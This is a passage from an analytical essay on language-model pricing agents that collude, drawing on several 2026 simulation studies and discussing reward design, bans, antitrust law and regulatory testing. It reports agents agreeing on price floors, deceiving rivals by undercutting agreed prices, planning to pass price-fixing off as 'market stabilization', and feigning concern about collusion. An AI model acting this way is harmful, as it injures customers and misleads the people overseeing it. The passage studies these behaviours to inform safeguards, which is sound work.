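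Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To see whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The next price rose by about 5 per cent of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. This effect is small, so the notes explain only part of the high prices. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

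The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than it was for the Q-learning programs. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel* (2026) points out that the evidence rests on correlations between one firm's price and the other's earlier price, on what the agents wrote, and on the replaced notes. Two firms can both charge a high price even if neither would punish a cut enough to make it unprofitable.

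### Agents that could talk to each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had already written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

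When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but competing sellers with the same costs and the same product will charge the same price too, because nobody can sell above the cheapest offer. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price stayed above the wholesale price of 10, and Anthropic doesn't report that figure or the number of runs. The written agreements are much better evidence of collusion.

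Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, has also tested models in a simulation where each runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make the most money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs with two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 made less money than either of the other models.

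In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents, and Andon Labs found that a larger share of its messages concerned coordination.

Calling price-fixing wrong did not prevent it. In one run, Fable 5 ruled it out as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered offering a rival an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The model also noted at one point that the customers were only simulated, and we can't tell from these runs whether it would behave better with real ones.

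A test in July shows how selfishness can break up a cartel. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes three models that each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three had been sharing customers equally and everyone then bought from Sol, the cut would have almost tripled Sol's profit while lowering the three models' combined profit by only a cent a bottle.

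Opus 5 was a worse offender than Sol. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, the model that had kept its word most often. Each broken truce benefits customers by lowering a price, but a joint-profit reward would remove the motive to break truces.

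### Adding the customers to the reward

The obvious fix is to include the customers' surplus in the reward. If customers' surplus has weight w and the firms' profits have weight 1, the price that maximizes the reward in the example is 12(1 − w)/(2 − w).

| Weight on customers | Price | Sellers' profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
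| 0.75 | 2.4 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The weight on customers' surplus changes the outcome gradually, unlike the weights in the first section's examples, and even a moderate weight recovers more than half of the lost total. But someone has to estimate that surplus, and an estimate of half the true figure has the same effect as halving the weight. The firms know the most about demand, but they gain from a low estimate.

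Even an estimate made in good faith can leave out some of the people harmed. At a price of 6, the sales records show 6 units sold. The customers who bought them paid 36 more than they would have under competition, which is exactly what the firms gained, so a developer working from those records would conclude that the agreement did no net harm. The records omit a loss of 18 to people who would have bought at the competitive price but bought nothing at 6. To measure that loss, the developer needs to know how many units would sell at lower prices, which means trying lower prices or using data from a market where firms compete.

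No firm would willingly give customers' interests full weight in its agent's reward, since the agent would then sell the product at cost. A marketplace could require this of every seller, but it would need a reason, and a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales may prefer higher prices.

### Forbidding the agreement

A ban needs no estimate of anyone's losses, and for language models it can be as simple as an instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical agents that valued future profits priced 22 per cent above the paper's benchmark when they ran on one model and 57 per cent above it when they ran on another. When the agents were explicitly told not to collude, prices fell to 28 to 30 per cent below the benchmark in most pairings and to 2 per cent below it in one.

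This looks like an overcorrection. The figures imply a benchmark of about 1.47, which is the competitive price in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where each unit costs 1. If costs are the same here, the agents with the lowest prices charged around 1.04 and earned roughly a tenth of the normal competitive profit. Their principals would have had grounds to complain, because an agent can refuse to collude without giving up that profit.

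A ban on agreeing prices also leaves other ways to collude. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents selling several products divided the market between them. Suppose the customers in the worked example are split equally between two towns, and the firms agree to take one town each. Each firm can then charge 6 without discussing prices with the other.

A developer can at least avoid rewarding agents of competing firms for their joint profit. This rule is easy to follow and still allows a joint-surplus reward for a buyer and a seller, which encourages useful trades. But it's incomplete, because deals between buyers and sellers can also restrict competition. In one of Andon Labs' simulations, Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

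### What competition law can reach

Competition law already forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. In the United States the Sherman Act does this, and in the July test Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of it. Because the law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, a price floor that two agents agreed by email would probably expose their owners to liability. The emails would also make the agreement unusually easy to prove. Firms that gave their agents a shared profit target would leave similar evidence.

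The law is much better equipped to deal with collusion produced by a joint-profit reward than with high prices that selfish agents learn to set without any agreement. As Calvano and colleagues note, antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, and their programs made none. A regulator could vet the agents' instructions, but Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording can raise prices.

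Testing the agents is more promising. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in a paper from Brazil's competition authority, propose simulated markets as an inexpensive tool for regulators. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a position paper that calls for certification before AI agents make market decisions. In a useful test, a simulated rival would cut its price once, and the tester would record whether the agent competes or punishes the rival. The test shouldn't rely on the agent's tone, because agents in the Brazilian simulations imitated concern about collusion when they could communicate.

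### How many bargains this affects

Most ordinary bargains have little effect on outsiders. When someone sells a folding bike to a colleague, nobody else's prices change, and at worst another colleague misses the chance to buy it. Dividing a book, two hats and three balls affects only the two parties. An agent that had to estimate how every such deal affects outsiders would work more slowly and make more mistakes, and it could use a supposed public benefit to excuse a poor result for its principal.

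This is a strong objection to putting third parties in every negotiator's reward. It is weaker for deals between firms that share customers, especially when there are few such firms. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion declined as the number of competitors rose, but remained substantial with three or four. Many local markets have four or fewer sellers, and several of those sellers may soon use the same model to set prices.

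Some buyer-seller deals also directly harm people outside them. If the sale in the price example creates a surplus of 40 but the delivery causes 50 worth of damage to a neighbour's property, the deal leaves the three people worse off by 10 in total, and every reward in the first section still favours it. A developer can often predict such harm from the type of deal. An agent that sells used bikes can ignore it, but one that negotiates waste disposal contracts needs someone other than the two parties to limit what it may agree to.
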